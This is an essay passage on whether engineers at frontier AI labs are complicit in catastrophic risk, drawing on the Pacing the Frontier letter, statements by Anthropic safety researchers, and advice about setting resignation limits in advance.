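Even if the engineer has every number right, Kutz would hold her accountable for what the lab does, because she intentionally takes part in it. The sum measures only the difference she makes. A result of minus 0.00001 would not make her more of a participant, and a result of plus 0.00007 would give her a reason to take part, perhaps a good one, but she would still be taking part. Even then, she would owe the people at risk an explanation, and if a catastrophe happened, she could not treat it as something that other people had done.

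Carlsmith disagrees, at least about what she should do. He thinks a particular person can be right to work at an organisation that is bad for the world, judged both by expected results and by moral rules that don't depend on results. Kutz could accept this about her choice and still deny that choosing well frees her from all responsibility.

The calculation also covers only one person at a time. If 1,000 engineers each added 0.00005 to the probability of catastrophe and their contributions were additive, together they would raise it by five percentage points, though each could truthfully say that her own share was tiny. The benefits of staying don't add up in the same way, because the engineers are all waiting for the same moment to speak, and each may expect someone else to do it.

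Finally, a positive balance does not give the engineer permission to gamble with people who have not agreed to the risk.

### A seat at the table

Demis Hassabis, who has far more power than any engineer, has defended staying. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised not to use the company's AI for military purposes. Hassabis later tried to get DeepMind a separate legal structure that would keep its AI safe without anyone having to trust Google, but Google refused. He told his biographer Sebastian Mallaby, in *The Infinity Machine*, that he had come to think such structures would not work. He thought a governance board would probably fail under real pressure, and strict limits set years in advance would probably be in the wrong places. He chose to build trust inside Google so that he could help decide safety issues when they came up.

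Alex Turner, who had failed to stop DeepMind's Pentagon deal from inside the company, replied that people with a seat at the table face the same pressure as a board would, but with worse incentives, because they own shares, are fond of their colleagues and think of themselves as part of the company. Outsiders also cannot see what they argued for. Turner judged their influence by its results, and Google had signed the Pentagon contract without binding limits. He conceded that Hassabis might have prevented something even worse.

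Hassabis and Turner also disagree about what a principle is. Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 announcement that removed Google's promises on weapons and surveillance. He has since said that the company's principles didn't change, because the fundamental one was always that benefits must substantially outweigh harms. Turner thinks a principle is a commitment made beforehand, so that a person can't talk himself out of it when the benefits look large. If someone's only principle is to weigh benefits against harms, others can never show that he broke it, and he may not notice when his weighing changes.

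The Pentagon contract is one case, and it is a worse test of Hassabis's influence than Turner suggests, because Hassabis had come to believe that AI companies should work with democratic governments and may not have been trying to get the limits Turner wanted. But the case counts heavily against the reasoning of employees who stayed because they expected Hassabis to insist on those limits. His position does let him reach governments. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) mentions that in July 2026 he proposed an official body that would test new models for dangers before their wide release. Ministers would have been less likely to read the same proposal from an outsider.

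### Two who confirmed the danger and stayed

Within hours of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, two senior colleagues backed his account of what people there believe. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026) and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

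Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, posted a longer explanation in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years, and that more senior people are generally more concerned. In his account, researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them. The plan, as far as there is one, is to make each generation of AI good enough at alignment work to align the next one better than people could. Marks works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely.

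Marks said developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible rivals. The second reason is the engineer's excuse about her replacement, applied to a whole company. It has the same weakness, because it holds only to the extent that the company builds its models to stay ahead of those rivals rather than to make money.

Neither man is hostile to Anthropic. In an earlier forum comment, Hubinger had called the company "very good" and told readers to bear in mind that he worked there. His statement about the missing plan is more persuasive because he had no wish to embarrass the company. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's warning became far more explosive once Hubinger supported it.

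### Pacing the Frontier

Marks pointed out that he had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking for help to slow down. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published it on 28 July 2026. They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

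The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause now but wanted the option of one later, with a third party to make sure that everybody kept to it.

The list had 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy made by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced an estimate from the first evening that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

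Dario Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Few staff petitions have been signed by the chief executive. The companies' support made the request more convincing to politicians, and within a week Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had backed it (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). But their support also meant that the signatories put no pressure on their employers, who did not need to change anything they were doing.

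Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, complained that the signatories had played down the danger. They began by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this was "not guaranteed". He replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising its effect on commuting times. Mowshowitz shared some of Soares's regret but defended the mild wording because it allowed people with very different fears to sign together.

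For someone deciding whether to stay, the statement shows that current employees can tell the public something nobody else can. A thousand former employees would have shown only that people who had left were worried. But one more signature hardly changed the list's effect and took only a few minutes, so signing can't justify years of work on making models more capable. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed, admitted that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now, uncomfortably, rather wished they were harder to find.

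### Whether candour helps

Hubinger and Marks have published their views, so they can never say that they didn't know. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, though, their responsibility depends on what they know, and they presumably held these views long before they posted them. Publishing proved what they knew but didn't add to it. A colleague who has the same fears and says nothing knows just as much, but she doesn't inform the public.

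Hubinger also removed much of the reassurance that his presence at Anthropic gives outsiders when he said the company had no plan for superintelligence. Some of that reassurance probably remains, because he added that the company was trying its best, and readers may trust a company more if it lets its staff be so blunt.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, thought their openness made matters worse. In his view, employees of an American company had announced that they were building something like a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. That last claim is unfair to Marks, who wrote that many staff desperately want to slow down. Newport doesn't believe that today's kind of AI can become superintelligent, so he was judging the employees by their own beliefs, and given those beliefs his anger is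 understandable.

He also suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI stop developing AI agents that run for days without supervision and have powerful hacking tools. He thought that the danger comes mostly from these agents, and that the companies could stop developing them with almost no loss of expected revenue. If he is right, an employee who fears a catastrophe can demand this specific change from her managers, and admitting in general terms that the work is dangerous is no substitute for doing so.

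Someone who believes there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction has a good reason to keep working for the company if he thinks his research makes extinction less likely. Marks can give this answer to listeners who think he would quit if he really believed in that risk. If his research does what he hopes, the answer is sound on any moral view that considers consequences, but an engineer who trains more capable models can't give the same justification.

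Speaking candidly ends an employee's silence and some of the false reassurance, and it can do real good, but it doesn't change what their daily work contributes. Its effect may also fade. When Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, first said that AI could kill everyone, it was news around the world. If he says it every few months and nothing follows, his worry will become a known fact about Anthropic, much as everybody in Lyndon Johnson's government knew that George Ball was against the Vietnam War.

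### Who changes whom

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks that staying for influence is a delusion. She addressed *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025) to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them have taken jobs at frontier labs. In 2016 Elmore thought it was worth placing safety-minded people in OpenAI, which was then small enough for them to shape its culture. But she argues that one new employee will not change the direction of a company with a thousand staff, investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way".

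She thought the worst consequence was silence. People who work at a lab, or hope to, keep quiet because of confidentiality agreements, their careers or loyalty to their friends, so the movement loses some of the people who could best argue for regulation. When someone asked whether labs would get worse if all the effective altruists left, she answered that almost nothing would change, because they weren't restraining the companies.

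One reader replied that a lab employee can do well-funded safety research, influence her colleagues and how the company releases its models, learn from the best people in the field, and blow the whistle to governments. Another thought that working at a lab gives people a better platform, and that people who want jobs in AI policy have even more reason to watch what they say. Both have a point, but most of these benefits depend on the employee still being willing to use them, which Elmore doubts.

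A third reader pointed out that people probably overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them. Across a whole group, the influence people exert must equal the influence they receive, yet almost everyone thinks she influences others more than they influence her. Suppose the engineer talks regularly to twenty colleagues, and that in each pair, both people move one per cent of the way towards the other's opinion. Each colleague has moved one per cent towards her, and she has moved almost twenty per cent towards them. Although the influence within each pair was equal, her opinion has changed noticeably and the company's has barely changed.

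Some evidence supports Elmore. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in Gizmodo) and that he had seen this in himself. But if working at a lab simply made people complacent, its most senior staff should be the least worried, and Marks reported the opposite. Perhaps the job changes what people are prepared to do about a danger more than whether they believe in it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and keeps working at a lab may have an excellent reason, or may have got used to the risk.

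*The moral critic of the AI industry* recounts that Elmore called Carlsmith a sellout when he joined Anthropic, but Carlsmith took this risk seriously. He had already published most of his views on AI, so anyone can check whether they drift, and he planned to keep in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. He refused to promise that his opinions would never move towards those of his new colleagues, because his colleagues might be right. That is reasonable, but if his opinions do move, he can't easily tell from inside whether his colleagues have persuaded him or worn him down.

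### Career advice

Some influential advisers disagree with Elmore. The charity 80,000 Hours, which helps people find careers that do a lot of good, has for years advertised selected jobs at frontier labs. Critics objected that readers could click through to an application form without learning why the job might do harm. The charity's staff replied that they found the question difficult but disagreed that advertising the jobs did more harm than good.

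Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic in 2025, thinks a company like Anthropic will be the best place for many people to steer powerful AI in a good direction. He argues that some ways of reducing the risks from AI are open only to a company that can compete at the frontier. His marriage to Anthropic's president gives him a large financial stake in the company, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

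Such advice is mostly for people who haven't joined yet. They are in George's position, and they have more bargaining power than they will have later. Before he started, Carlsmith settled what he could publish. An engineer three years into the job can still ask for such terms, but by then she has colleagues she would hate to leave, and her managers have seen her accept things she disliked.

### Limits fixed in advance

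An employee can justify staying more easily if she first changes her work. If the engineer moves from improving training methods to testing models for dangerous behaviour, she removes most of the added risk in the sum and can still object at the decisive moment. If her managers won't let her move, their refusal is evidence of how much influence she has.

Instead of guessing at her own courage, she could also spend the next year recording every decision she thinks is seriously wrong, whether she objected, and what happened. If she objected to one out of ten, 0.1 is a better estimate of her willingness than 0.3, at least until she objects more often, and by the invented numbers she should leave.

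She needs limits as well, and she has to fix them before she reaches them. One of Elmore's readers suggested committing publicly to yellow lines, at which a person would seriously consider leaving, and red lines, at which she would have promised to go. The engineer's note might look like this:

- **Yellow:** the lab weakens a commitment in its published safety policy. She objects in writing within a week and decides within a month whether to stay.
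- **Red:** the lab releases a model that has failed a test which the policy, as it stands today, requires it to pass. She resigns and says why.

The words "as it stands today" matter because labs have rewritten their policies. If her limit refers to whatever the policy says at the time, the lab can change that limit by rewriting the policy.

Fixed limits can fail even if they are public. Hassabis and Jeff Dean signed a 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons but stayed at Google when it signed the Pentagon contract. The pledge didn't say what counted as support for such weapons or what signatories would do if their own employer provided it. A useful limit specifies an event that other people could recognise and what the employee will do if it happens.

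Hassabis's worry that people will set the wrong limits is fair, since nobody knows what the dangerous models of 2028 will be like. The engineer can deal with it by reviewing her limits every six months. But she should change them only when the lab isn't about to cross one, and explain any change to the people she told about the original limits.

Colleagues at the lab are under the same pressures as she is and may be moving their own limits. She would do better to share hers with two or three friends who don't work in the industry, and ask them to raise the subject every few months whether or not she does.

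She must also be able to keep her word. The reader also suggested living well below a lab salary, saving the difference, and having enough friends outside the company that leaving would not mean losing all of her friends. Carlsmith said he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic and see its shares lose their value. He also said that if he could no longer write as freely as he wanted, that would be a strong reason to leave. This is a good limit because he will notice when he has stopped writing.

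If the lab crosses her red line, the people she told can confirm that she set it beforehand. This will make it harder for the lab to say that she had wanted to leave anyway, and anyone who hears her warning will know which event prompted it.
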